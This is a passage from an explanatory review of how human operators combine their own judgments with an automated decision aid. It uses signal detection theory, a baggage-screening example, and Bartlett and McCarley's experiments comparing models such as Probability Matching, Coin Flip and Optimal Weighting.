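In the running example, the screener's hit rate is 0.841 and the aid's is 0.933. Under Yes/Yes the pair's hit rate is 0.841 × 0.933, or 0.785, and its false alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.067, or 0.011. So

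d′ = z(0.785) − z(0.011) = 0.79 + 2.30 = 3.09

and c = 0.76, a strong leaning towards No. Under No/No the hit rate is 0.989 and the false alarm rate is 0.215, which gives the same d′ of 3.09 and a c of −0.76.

Yes/Yes and No/No match so closely because the screener and the aid are both unbiased. Bartlett and McCarley report only No/No, on the grounds that the two rules make symmetrical predictions. That is reasonable with an unbiased aid, but it would not be with the Yes-leaning aid from the first section's table, which has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.13. Combining that aid with the same screener gives a d′ of 3.01 under Yes/Yes and 3.57 under No/No.

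An operator can follow the Yes/Yes or No/No rule without knowing how reliable they or the aid are. Under Yes/Yes, the operator applies their usual criterion after the aid says Yes, so the predicted bias c is 0, and always answers No after the aid says No, so c is +∞. Under No/No, the operator always answers Yes after a Yes, so c is −∞, and applies their usual criterion after a No, so c is 0. People who followed one of these rules would be easy to recognise, because the aid would affect their answers after only one of its two cues.

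Under Yes/Yes, the pair's d′ of 3.09 is higher than the aid's 3.00, but the pair makes more mistakes. When half the bags contain knives, the pair judges 88.7% of bags correctly, compared with 93.3% for the aid alone. The rule reduces false alarms to 11 in 1,000 but misses 215 knives in 1,000, which is a bad trade for someone who minds both errors equally. The higher d′ helps only someone who wants a strong bias toward answering "no" anyway. If engineers made the aid stricter until its false alarm rate was also 1.1%, it would catch about 757 knives in 1,000, compared with the pair's 785.

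Even that small advantage requires a fairly good screener. With this aid, the screener needs a d′ of about 1.9 for either rule to match the aid's d′ of 3. A screener with a d′ of 1 would lower the pair's d′ to 2.41, because under Yes/Yes the screener can clear knives that the aid has correctly flagged.

Shared mistakes lower the pair's d′ here too. By the formulas, both miss the same knife 1.1% of the time, but a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 3.2%. The pair's d′ then falls from 3.09 to 2.71 under either rule, lower than the aid's d′ alone.

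Pollack and Madans compared people working with an automated detector against these predictions. According to Bartlett and McCarley, the participants' sensitivity was lower than either rule predicts. Neither rule takes any skill to apply, so someone could have collected the person's and the machine's answers separately, combined them mechanically and obtained a higher d′ than the participants did with both answers in front of them. But the combined answers might have had an unwanted bias toward yes or no, and d′ doesn't show how many errors the participants made.

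### When a safety designer would want either rule

Designers can build either rule into a procedure, whatever the operator would choose. If the airport searches a bag by hand whenever the screener or the software flags it, the rule is No/No. If screeners look only at bags the software has flagged, the rule is Yes/Yes, because a bag is stopped only if both flag it.

With the second arrangement, the pair is right on 88.7% of bags if the screener keeps the criterion at 0. If the screener lowers it to −1.32, the pair is right on 94.1%, as in the previous section. A designer who imposes Yes/Yes should therefore tell screeners that every bag they see is already suspect and that they should need less evidence than usual.

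Whether to stop bags on which the aid and the screener disagree depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In a batch of 1,000 bags with knives and 1,000 harmless bags, the screener would pass 148 knives and 56 harmless bags that the aid flags, and would stop 56 knives and 148 harmless bags that the aid clears. No/No stops both groups. Compared with following the aid, it catches 56 more knives but causes 148 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Yes/Yes passes both groups, which is best if a false alarm is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a miss. Between those limits, the best policy is to follow the aid.

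The limits change a lot when signals are rare. Suppose again that only 20 bags in 1,000 contain a knife. No/No is then worth using only if a miss is more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm, and Yes/Yes is better than following the aid if a miss is less than about 19 times as bad. A ratio above 130 seems plausible when a miss lets a knife onto an aircraft and a false alarm leads to a two-minute bag search, but far-fetched for a factory checking biscuits.

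Out of 1,000 bags at that checkpoint, No/No would catch nearly all of the 20 knives but would also stop about 211 harmless bags. Yes/Yes would catch about 16 knives and stop only about 10 harmless bags.

Wickens and Colcombe describe the same conflict in alarm design. Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false. Operators then tend to respond to alarms late or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

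That effect undermines No/No wherever the operator makes the final decision, because a screener who has begun to ignore alarms no longer stops every bag the aid flags. A designer who wants No/No may therefore have to prevent screeners from dismissing alarms on their own.

Low thresholds can still be the right choice. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task, similar to keeping an aircraft steady, while an imperfect alert warned them of conflicts with other traffic. In one experiment the alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in another it produced four false alarms for every miss. The pilots followed the second alert less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe took this to justify accepting more false alarms. However, the pilots could check the traffic display before acting, so a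 false alarm did less harm than it would under a strict No/No rule.

### Coin Flip

Under Coin Flip, the pair keeps any answer that both members give and settles each disagreement at random, with equal chances for each side. Bahrami and colleagues included it as the outcome to expect if partners share only their choices and never learn who was right. Migdał and colleagues call the same model Random Responder and suggest that it could also arise if the winner of an argument depends on charisma or persuasiveness, which may be unrelated to accuracy.

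An operator might defer to an aid at some times and not at others for no good reason. Bartlett and McCarley proposed Coin Flip as a model of such operators because it is so inefficient. People had regularly done worse with aids than more efficient rules predict, so an inefficient rule might describe them more accurately.

The pair's hit rate has three parts. Both members may say Yes to a knife, or the operator alone may say Yes and win the toss, or the aid alone may say Yes and win it:

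HR(pair) = HR(operator) × HR(aid) + ½ × HR(operator) × [1 − HR(aid)] + ½ × [1 − HR(operator)] × HR(aid)

The products cancel, which leaves

HR(pair) = ½ × [HR(operator) + HR(aid)]

The false alarm rate is likewise the average of the two false alarm rates. Tossing a coin over each disagreement therefore gives the same result as tossing one before every bag to decide whose answer will count, because the toss makes no difference when the two agree.

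For the screener and the aid, the hit rate is ½ × (0.841 + 0.933), or 0.887, and the false alarm rate is 0.113. This gives a d′ of 2.42, between the screener's 2 and the aid's 3. Bahrami and colleagues instead average the two members' sensitivities, which would give 2.5. Their formula describes the slope of the response curve where the two displays are almost identical. With easier cases, averaging the hit rates gives a slightly lower d′ than averaging the sensitivities, because each further unit of d′ adds less to the hit rate.

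The screener doesn't need to know anything to use this rule. After a Yes from the aid, the screener keeps every Yes of their own and changes half of their Noes to Yes. The hit rate is then 0.921 and the false alarm rate is 0.579, so c = −0.80. After a No from the aid, c = 0.80.

### Probability Matching

Probability Matching changes the odds of the toss. The operator sides with the aid in a disagreement with a probability equal to the aid's reliability. If R is that reliability,

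HR(pair) = R × HR(aid) + (1 − R) × HR(operator)

FAR(pair) = R × FAR(aid) + (1 − R) × FAR(operator)

With R = 0.933, the pair's hit rate is 0.927 and its false alarm rate is 0.073. Its d′ is 2.91, slightly lower than the d′ from copying the aid every time. The screener needs to know how reliable the aid is, but not whether the aid is the better judge. The instructions in these experiments usually state the aid's reliability.

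The name comes from an old finding about how people guess. Suppose a red light comes on in 70% of trials and a green light in the other 30%, in random order. Predicting red every time gives the highest accuracy, 70%. Many people instead predict red on about 70% of trials and green on the rest, so that their guesses match the frequencies. They are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Bartlett and McCarley cite reviews of this research by Vulkan (2000) and by Koehler and James (2014).

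People do something similar with automation. Bartlett and McCarley cite *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, a 1995 paper by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, and a 2002 study by Wiegmann. They are referring to tasks in which operators couldn't see the raw data and had only the automation's answer.

This makes the comparison with a screener rather loose. Someone who can't see the bag and decides not to follow a 93%-reliable aid must give the opposite answer, which is right only 7% of the time. Probability matching would lower that person's overall accuracy from 93% to 87%. A screener who doesn't follow the aid relies on the image and is right 84% of the time, so overall accuracy drops only from 93.3% to 92.7%. People may match probabilities in one situation and not in the other, and a habit that lowers a screener's accuracy so little would be hard to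 unlearn from experience.

The rule also makes little sense with a poor aid. A screener with an unaided d′ of 2.00 who deferred to an aid with a d′ of 1 at the matching rate of 69% would drop to a d′ of 1.27. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports that a 60%-reliable aid did not improve people's discrimination, while 85%- and 96%-reliable aids did.

The predicted bias is c = −1.95 after a Yes and 1.95 after a No, further from zero than the optimal criteria of ±1.32, although the pair's d′ is lower than the optimal 3.27. A Probability Matching screener overrules the aid too rarely and also on the wrong bags, because the screener chooses them at random, regardless of how clear the image is.

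### Deferring with a fixed probability

Coin Flip and Probability Matching are the same model with different numbers in it. If the operator defers to the aid with probability q, then

HR(pair) = q × HR(aid) + (1 − q) × HR(operator)

and the false alarm rate follows the same pattern. Coin Flip sets q at 0.5 and Probability Matching sets it at the aid's reliability. Best Decides fits as well, with q at 1 when the aid is better and 0 when the operator is. The operator in the first section who deferred on 58% of trials is another case. Bartlett and McCarley call the general version, in which q can take any value, the discrete-state deferment model.

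No value of q makes the pair perform better than its better member, because each of the pair's rates is an average of the members' own rates. For the same reason, these predictions don't depend on whether the operator and the aid tend to make the same mistakes. Overlapping errors reduce the number of disagreements but don't change the averages.

Yes/Yes and No/No don't belong to this family because the probability of deferring to the aid depends on its cue. When the operator and the aid disagree under No/No, the operator defers if the aid's cue is Yes and overrules it if the cue is No.

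The table gives each rule's results for the running example, with equal numbers of knives and harmless bags.

| Rule | HR | FAR | d′ | c after Yes | c after No | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Decides | 0.933 | 0.067 | 3.00 | −∞ | +∞ | 93.3% |
| Yes/Yes | 0.785 | 0.011 | 3.09 | 0 | +∞ | 88.7% |
| No/No | 0.989 | 0.215 | 3.09 | −∞ | 0 | 88.7% |
| Coin Flip | 0.887 | 0.113 | 2.42 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 88.7% |
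| Probability Matching | 0.927 | 0.073 | 2.91 | −1.95 | 1.95 | 92.7% |

Coin Flip, Yes/Yes and No/No produce exactly the same number of errors, even though their d′ values differ by 0.67. When the person and the aid disagree about a bag, Yes/Yes lets it through, No/No stops it, and Coin Flip does each half the time. Coin Flip's errors are therefore an even mixture of misses and false alarms, and d′ is lower for an even mixture than for the same number of errors concentrated in one type.

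The bias values are hard to tell apart in practice, because an experiment can't record an infinite c. In a block of 100 trials, the aid would flag about 47 knives and 3 harmless bags. If a screener always agreed with the aid and the experimenter added half a response to each count, the hit rate would be 47.5/48 and the false alarm rate 3.5/4, which gives a c of −1.73. A Probability Matching screener would disagree with the aid on about 20 of the 100 bags but overrule it on only one or two of them, so their measured bias after a Yes cue would often be −1.73 too.

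## When the aid also reports how strong its evidence is

An aid that answers only Yes or No gives the same answer for a bag it barely flagged as for one with an obvious knife. Suppose the baggage aid works like the simulated aid in the dot-judging task, giving each bag a number and answering Yes when that number is above zero. The numbers centre on 1.5 for bags with knives and −1.5 for harmless ones. The further a number is from zero, the stronger the aid's evidence, and the aid could show that distance beside its answer as a rating.

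If half the bags contain a knife, a Yes rated 0.1 is correct 57% of the time and a Yes rated 3 is correct 99.99% of the time. A screener who can't see the ratings knows only that the aid is correct 93% of the time on average. The aid gives about 14% of bags a rating below 0.5, and those bags account for two-thirds of its errors. A screener who saw the ratings could therefore tell which answers to doubt.

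### Optimal Weighting

In the Contingent Criterion model, every Yes from the aid adds 2.64 to the log odds of a knife. With a rating, the amount can vary from bag to bag. Let y be the aid's number and x the screener's own impression of the bag, each measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between its two curves. By the same algebra that gave ln β = c·d′, the aid's number adds d′A·y to the log odds and the screener's impression adds d′H·x. If their errors are independent and half the bags contain a knife, the total is

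log odds of a knife = d′H·x + d′A·y

A screener who considers both kinds of error equally bad should answer Yes when this total is above zero. This is the Optimal Weighting model, which Bartlett and McCarley take from Sorkin and Dai (1994). It weights each party's evidence in proportion to that party's sensitivity.

For the screener and the aid, the total is 2x + 3y. It averages 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5, or 6.5, for bags with knives and −6.5 for harmless ones, so the averages are 13 apart. The variances of independent quantities add, which makes the variance of the total 2² + 3², also 13. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives 13/√13, or 3.61. The distance and the variance are always equal in this way, so in general

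d′(pair) = √(d′H² + d′A²)

The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper omits the squares. Without them, the pair's d′ would be √5, or 2.24, well below the aid's own.

Optimal Weighting amounts to a criterion that changes with the aid's rating. The screener's criterion should be −0.3 after a Yes rated 0.2 and −3 after a Yes rated 2. Without ratings, the screener has to use −1.32 after every Yes, which gives weak answers too much weight and strong ones too little.

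In 1,000 bags, the aid alone makes about 67 errors. A screener who makes the best use of its Yes-or-No answers reduces that to 51, and one who makes the best use of its ratings reduces it to 36. Adding the ratings therefore prevents about as many errors (15) as adding the screener does (16).

### How little equal weights cost

Optimal Weighting is demanding for the operator. Bartlett and McCarley point out that operators would need to know how their own impressions vary for signals and for noise, how the aid's numbers vary, and whether they or the aid is better, and by how much. Operators would then have to calculate a weighted average on every trial.

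Someone who knew none of this might give both pieces of evidence the same weight. In the Uniform Weighting model, which Bartlett and McCarley credit to Sorkin, Hays and West (2001), the operator simply adds x and y. The averages for signals and noise are then d′H + d′A apart, and the standard deviation is √2, so

d′(pair) = (d′H + d′A)/√2

In the running example this gives 3.54, and the pair makes only about three extra errors in 1,000 bags. Even a screener who got the weights backwards, treating their own evidence as the better by a ratio of three to two, would reach 3.33, which is still above 3.27, the most anyone can achieve with the aid's Yes-or-No answers.

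Wrong weights therefore can't easily explain a poor result. To bring the pair's d′ down to 2.5, the screener would have to give the aid's number less than a fifth of the weight they give their own impression, when the correct weight is one and a half times that of their own impression. Bartlett and McCarley likewise doubted that their participants did badly because they couldn't estimate the proper weights.

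Bartlett and McCarley suggest a simpler rule than averaging, which is to defer to the aid when its rating is high and overrule it otherwise. If the screener copied every answer rated above 0.5 and judged the remaining bags alone, the pair's d′ would be 3.41. A badly chosen cutoff of 1 would still give 3.21.

| How the screener uses the aid | d′ | Errors in 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 3.00 | 67 |
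| Best criteria for a plain Yes or No | 3.27 | 51 |
| Copies answers rated above 0.5, judges the rest alone | 3.41 | 44 |
| Best criteria when the aid marks each answer weak or strong | 3.53 | 39 |
| Uniform Weighting of the exact numbers | 3.54 | 39 |
| Optimal Weighting of the exact numbers | 3.61 | 36 |

The row for weak and strong answers assumes that the aid labels an answer strong if its rating is above 0.7. Adding these two labels recovers more than three-quarters of the sensitivity that is lost with a plain Yes or No, so an aid can be much more useful without displaying precise numbers.

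Equal weights lose little sensitivity only when the two parties are fairly similar and make independent errors. If one party's d′ is less than about 41% of the other's, the pair does worse under Uniform Weighting than its better member would alone. Similarly, most of Bahrami and colleagues' pairs did worse than their better member when this ratio was below 40%.

Equal weighting also loses more sensitivity when the screener and the aid tend to make the same mistakes. If their evidence had a correlation of 0.5, the best attainable d′ would be 3.06, which would require giving the aid's number four times the weight of the screener's impression. Equal weights would give 2.89, which is worse than copying the aid.

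People seem to drift towards equal weights when they have many pieces of information to combine. In a Purdue University dissertation, *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, observers judged displays of three, six, nine or fifteen elements, some more informative than others. They gave the more informative elements extra weight only when the display had three elements, and even then much less than the optimal strategy required.

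### Alarms with more than two levels

Engineers have mostly designed aids to report the strength of their evidence in a few levels. A likelihood alarm has at least two thresholds, so it can give a warning when a problem is possible and an alarm when one is probable.

Reporting the strength of the evidence is most useful when signals are rare. If only 20 bags in 1,000 contain a knife, about four in five of the baggage aid's alarms are false. If the aid instead gave a full alarm only for numbers above 1.5 and a warning for numbers between 0 and 1.5, about 88% of the alarms would be correct, compared with about 12% of the warnings. A busy screener could immediately stop the bags that set off alarms and spend their time looking closely at the bags that set off warnings.

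Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alarm with four levels, from no alarm to an urgent one, in 1988. People performed better with it than with a binary alarm, but only under a high workload, and the experiment had only four participants. St. John and Manes (2002) also found a benefit, with a visual search aid that ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale. Bartlett and McCarley list four more studies in which people did better with graded cues.

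Other experiments found no advantage. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did no better with a three-level traffic alert than with a two-level one. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared a binary alarm with three-stage and four-stage alarms, and Bartlett and McCarley count that study as a failure to replicate the benefit.

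The systems did different jobs, which helps explain the mixed results. The levels in Wickens and Colcombe's alert represented different distances between aircraft, not the probability that the alert was correct. In several alarm studies, the operator also had a second task, so a graded alarm could help by showing which alerts deserved attention, even if the operator never combined its evidence with their own. Better performance in such a study is therefore not good evidence for Optimal Weighting.

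### One aid, five formats

The dot-judging task isolates how people combine evidence, since they have nothing else to do. In their 2017 experiments with it, Bartlett and McCarley found that a numerical rating helped people no more than a plain answer, possibly because the number meant little to them. A display such as "Orange 2.14" is hard to interpret without knowing how the aid's numbers are distributed, and people were told only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

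In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) therefore tried other ways of expressing the same evidence. They kept the task and the aid's 93% reliability the same. In the first two of three experiments, the aid gave its answer with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it described its confidence in words, either alone or with a spatial display.

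These formats leave different amounts of work to the operator. For an aid with a d′ of 3, a raw value of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, or an 82% chance of being right when signals and noise are equally common. An operator who sees the raw value has to know the aid's sensitivity to convert it, while the likelihood ratio and the percentage already include it. If people could also judge their own evidence as a likelihood ratio, they could combine the two optimally by multiplying them, without any further weighting.

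Participants reached similar sensitivities with all the formats, and their performance matched the predictions of some of the least efficient models. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, reports that the aid improved discrimination but that people used it very inefficiently with every format. So difficulty in understanding raw numbers is unlikely to be the main problem.

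Bartlett and McCarley had concluded from the 2017 results that participants probably disregarded the ratings entirely, but participants who gave the ratings too little weight could also have shown low sensitivity. In the running example, a screener who ignored the ratings and made a quarter of the optimal criterion shift would reach a d′ of 2.53. A screener who used every rating, but gave it an eighth of the proper weight relative to their own evidence, would reach about 2.5. Both would agree with the aid more often when its rating was high, because highly rated answers are more often correct. But among bags with knives that the aid flagged, only the second screener's agreement would rise with the rating, so an experimenter could tell the two apart by looking only at those bags.

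### When people can ask for help

The aid in these experiments gave its answer whether or not the participant wanted it. In *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty*, Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2025) let people decide on each trial of a classification task whether to request the aid's answer. That answer was either binary and shown separately from the stimulus, graded and shown separately, or graded and shown as part of the same display as the stimulus.

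People asked for help more often when the stimulus was hard to judge and when the aid was highly sensitive, which are both sensible reasons. But they also asked more often when the display integrated the aid's cue with the stimulus, the arrangement that produced the highest aided sensitivity.

The separate graded display did worst, although it carried more information than the binary one. People requested it less often, which lowered their sensitivity. Ben Yaakov and colleagues therefore recommend graded cues where a designer can build them into the picture, and binary cues otherwise. An earlier conference abstract with the same title, by Ben-Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2023), describes an online experiment with 171 participants and the same three designs. How the aid presented its information affected both performance and trust.

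These results fit the 2019 ones better than they first appear to, because changing a number into a percentage or a phrase still leaves the operator with two separate pieces of evidence to judge and combine. An integrated display could do some of the combining. At a checkpoint, for example, software might tint the image of a bag more deeply as its evidence for a knife grew stronger, so that the screener saw both kinds of evidence at once.

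However, Ben Yaakov and colleagues did not test a binary cue that was part of the stimulus display, so the advantage of their best arrangement might come from the integration alone, with the grading adding little. Integration also made worthless warnings harder to ignore in Meyer's production-line experiment, so a tint that helps people use good advice could also make it harder for them to discount bad advice.

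### The effort of using a rating

Bartlett and McCarley's preferred explanation for the wasted ratings is that people save effort. In the 2017 task, the aid's judgment appeared for one second before the dots did, so using the rating meant reading a number and remembering it while judging them. A participant who remembered only "orange" had less to do and was still right most of the time.

The low demand for Ben Yaakov and colleagues' separate graded display is consistent with this explanation, since people could avoid the extra effort by not asking for it. The third experiment of 2019 counts somewhat against a narrow version of the explanation, because a phrase expressing confidence should be easier to read and remember than a number with decimals, yet it didn't help. If effort is the reason, the hard part is probably combining the two judgments.

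More information can make a decision feel harder. In *Choose and Use*, Ben Yaakov and Meyer (2024) had 75 engineering students play a physician deciding whether patients needed treatment. Each patient's condition appeared as a number that supported a d′ of 1.5, and before each block the students could buy up to two decision aids, each equally sensitive. Students who bought no aid reached a d′ of 1.13, those who bought one reached 1.37, and those who bought two reached 1.94. Their average workload ratings also rose, from 6.3 with no aid to 7.5 with one and 8.0 with two.

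Among the students who bought two aids, workload was higher when both gave new information than when one repeated what the patient's number already showed. Ben Yaakov and Meyer think conflicts between the sources may be the cause. The students chose how many aids to buy, so some of these differences may come from the students rather than the aids. Still, the students without an aid had only one number to read and fell well short of 1.5, so people can lose information even when they have nothing to combine.

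Telling people why an aid reached its answer may be more useful than telling them how likely the answer is to be correct. Tatasciore et al. (2024) varied how much of its reasoning an aid showed and whether it gave an estimate of its accuracy for each case. When the aid showed more of its reasoning, people used it more accurately and reached correct decisions faster. Operators can check a reason. For example, a screener who learns that the software responded to a thin metal edge near the handle can look there, which they couldn't do with only a rating of 0.5.

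A designer could also have software, rather than the operator, combine the judgments. The screener would rate each bag before seeing the aid's judgment, and the software would add the two ratings with suitable weights. This would avoid the mental arithmetic, but the screener would no longer make the final decision, and the result would depend on how consistently the screener rated the bags.

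## The experiment that compared seven models

The early experiments showed that people shift their criterion less than the optimal Contingent Criterion model requires, but they didn't show whether some other rule would describe people better. In 2017 Bartlett and McCarley measured each participant's unaided sensitivity, calculated the performance that seven models predicted for that person with an aid, and compared the predictions with the person's actual performance. The models were Optimal Weighting, Uniform Weighting, the optimal Contingent Criterion model, No/No, Best Decides, Probability Matching and Coin Flip.

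### Sorting orange samples from blue

Participants imagined that they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral, vibranium, into an orange strain and a blue one. Each sample was a picture of 256 × 256 dots, all either orange or blue. Each dot had a 52% chance of being orange in orange samples and a 48% chance in blue samples. With 65,536 dots, the majority colour almost always matched the strain, so a computer counting them would almost never make a mistake. The uncertainty in this task therefore came almost entirely from the limits of people's vision and attention.

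According to the cover story, the aid tested each sample's chemistry, so participants had reason to think it had information they couldn't see. The instructions gave its reliability as 93% and told participants to use it to help them decide, though they could disagree with it any time they wished.

After the aid's answer, the picture stayed on the screen until the participant chose a colour. A message then showed whether the choice was correct. Everyone did 50 practice trials alone and 50 with the aid before the two main blocks of 100 trials. By the end, each participant had seen 150 of the aid's answers and learned whether each one was right.

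Bartlett and McCarley ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, with 40 participants, the aid gave its answer with a numerical rating of strength. In the second, with 37, it gave only the answer. The third, with 36, brought back the rating and added a score. Participants gained 5 points for each correct choice and lost 5 for each error, and the screen showed a running total. All the participants came from Flinders University in South Australia, and each received 10 Australian dollars for about 45 minutes.

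Five people had an unaided d′ below 0.5, which suggested that they had misunderstood the task or ignored the instructions. Bartlett and McCarley excluded these five, four from the first experiment and one from the second, which left 36 participants in each. Including them did not change the pattern of results.

### Better than working alone, worse than copying

Averaged over the three experiments, participants working alone identified 82% of orange samples and called 14% of blue samples orange. They were right 84% of the time, the same as the screener in the running example. With the aid, they identified 90% of orange samples, called 9% of blue samples orange, and were right 90% of the time. Someone who copied the aid on every trial would have been right 93% of the time.

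The aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third. The pooled rise was 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.67. The table shows how far each model's prediction was from participants' actual aided d′. A positive error means the model predicted a higher d′ than participants achieved.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Pooled error | 95% interval |
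|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Uniform Weighting | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 to 1.03 |
| Optimal Contingent Criterion | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| No/No | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| Best Decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Probability Matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
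| Coin Flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.38 to −0.16 |

Perfect use of the aid's Yes-or-No answers would have raised d′ by 1.23 (the actual rise of 0.54 plus the error of 0.69), so participants got less than half of the possible benefit. Leaving every decision to the better of the two judges would have raised d′ by 0.83.

Probability Matching came closest in all three experiments, though it probably overestimated aided d′ slightly. In the pooled data, the probability that it did so is 96%. Bartlett and McCarley say in their abstract that performance was closest to the two least efficient models, Probability Matching and Coin Flip. But in the pooled data, Coin Flip was only slightly closer than Best Decides (off by 0.27 versus 0.29), and in the second and third experiments Best Decides was closer.

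People seem to benefit more from working with each other than with an aid. McCarley (2020) reported in a conference talk, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, that people working with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. The human pairs in Bahrami and colleagues' experiments could discuss each disagreement, but a person can't discuss a sample with an aid that displays a message such as "Orange 2.14".

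### Ratings and points made little difference

The aid helped slightly more in the second experiment, where it gave no ratings, than in the first (a difference of 0.07, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.41). Bartlett and McCarley took this as a sign that participants ignored the ratings, but the interval is wide enough that the ratings could have helped by up to 0.27. Going by the pooled errors, perfect use of the ratings would have added about 0.31 to what perfect use of plain answers could achieve. The low performance in all three experiments is better evidence that participants ignored the ratings, as is Bartlett and McCarley's later study, in which changing the format of the ratings didn't help either.

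The scoring system also had no clear effect. The aid's benefit was 0.10 larger in the third experiment than in the first, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.47. Participants had little reason to change what they were doing, since everyone got the same 10 dollars and the possible gain in points was small. Over 100 trials, a participant who was right 90% of the time would score 400, and one who copied the aid would score about 430. Bartlett and McCarley accept that stronger incentives or different feedback might have led people to use the aid better.

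### What people did after each cue

Probability Matching predicted aided d′ almost correctly, but people could have reached that d′ by using a different strategy. To check, Bartlett and McCarley measured each participant's bias, c, separately for trials on which the aid's judgment was "orange" (a Yes) and trials on which it was "blue" (a No).

The two values were 1.26 apart in the first experiment, 1.33 in the second and 1.27 in the third, so people leaned towards the aid's answer. The values below are approximate because they are worked back from the pooled errors.

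| | c after Yes | c after No |
|---|---|---|
| What participants did | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Coin Flip | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Optimal Contingent Criterion | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| Probability Matching | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| No/No | −∞ | 0.1 |

None of these models fits. Coin Flip comes closest, and its prediction after a No in the second experiment was within the margin of error, but it had clearly underestimated sensitivity in every experiment. Best Decides does no better than the models in the table, because it predicts that anyone less sensitive than the aid will always agree with it. Bartlett and McCarley did not test the two weighting models this way, but their predictions of aided d′ had already proved the least accurate.

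Probability Matching does worst, predicting a bias about three times too large. Part of that gap is an artefact of adding half a response to each count when the aid makes only three or four mistakes with each cue. For the screener with a d′ of 2, perfect Probability Matching would produce an average measured c of about −1.5 after a Yes, rather than the theoretical −1.95, but that is still far from the observed −0.6.

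When the aid wrongly flags a harmless bag, the screener goes along with the mistake 94% of the time under Probability Matching, but only 34% of the time with a criterion of −0.6.

Yet the two ways of working lead to almost the same d′, 2.91 for Probability Matching and 2.89 for criteria of −0.6 and 0.6. In 1,000 bags, half of them with knives, the Probability Matching screener overrules the aid about 14 times, about 4 of them correctly. The screener who shifts the criterion overrules it about 95 times, about 44 of them correctly. The aid alone makes 67 errors, the first screener 73 and the second 74. d′ alone therefore can't distinguish a screener who hardly ever overrules the aid, and chooses blindly when to do so, from one who overrules it often and with some judgment.

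### Fitting the models to the data

None of the seven models has a free parameter for how far people shift the criterion or how often they defer, so Bartlett and McCarley fitted two more flexible models. One was a Contingent Criterion model with free criteria after each cue, which covers both optimal and sluggish shifts. The other was a deference model with a free probability of deferring, which generalizes Coin Flip and Probability Matching. They also fitted No/No and Best Decides, but not the models that use ratings.

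All four fits were hierarchical. Each participant had their own sensitivity and criterion, assumed to come from group-wide normal distributions. Their unaided sensitivity carried over to the aided trials.

To compare the fits, Bartlett and McCarley used the Deviance Information Criterion, or DIC, which Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Bayesian Measures of Model Complexity and Fit*, had introduced. The deviance is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data, so a model that makes the data more probable has a lower deviance. DIC averages the deviance over the plausible parameter values and adds a penalty for the effective number of parameters:

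DIC = average deviance + effective number of parameters

Lower values are better.

| Model | DIC |
|---|---|
| No/No | 4120 |
| Best Decides | 2652 |
| Deference with a free probability | 2377 |
| Deference, with one parameter fixed | 2374 |
| Contingent Criterion with free criteria | 2375 |

No/No performed very poorly, although its prediction of aided d′ had been off by only 0.46. From participants' average unaided rates, it predicts that they would call 20% of blue samples orange when using the aid, but they called only 9% orange. Best Decides did better, but it predicts that everyone less sensitive than the aid performs exactly as the aid does, so it cannot account for differences between them.

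Deference and the Contingent Criterion model effectively tied, with DIC scores 1 point apart. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that a model within 1 or 2 points of the best one deserves consideration, and that one 3 to 7 points behind has considerably less support. *Frequently Asked Questions about DIC*, a help page for the statistics program WinBUGS, advises against reporting only the best model when the gap is below 5 and the models lead to very different conclusions. Both conditions hold here, since the two models give quite different accounts of how people make decisions.

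Even the drop in DIC from 2377 to 2374 when Bartlett and McCarley fixed a parameter of the deference model may just be random error in the simulations, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues say is hard to assess for DIC. The parameter had already been estimated at 2.00, with an interval from 2.00 to 2.00, so it added no flexibility and fixing it should have left the DIC almost unchanged.

The tie probably arose because the fits used each person's total hits and false alarms in the aided block. Those totals can't easily separate deference from small shifts, for the same reason that d′ can't. Best Decides had a DIC of only 2652, which suggests that the fits used totals. Under that model, a participant less sensitive than the aid never disagrees with it. If the fits had treated the answers after each cue separately, a single disagreement by such a participant would have had a probability of zero,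 and the model's deviance would have been infinite.

### Why Bartlett and McCarley preferred small shifts

The fitted criteria were −0.54 after a Yes and 0.60 after a No, while the best values for these participants were −1.19 and 1.19. On average, people made about 48% of the optimal shift. They treated an aid that was 93% accurate roughly as they should have treated one that was 78% accurate.

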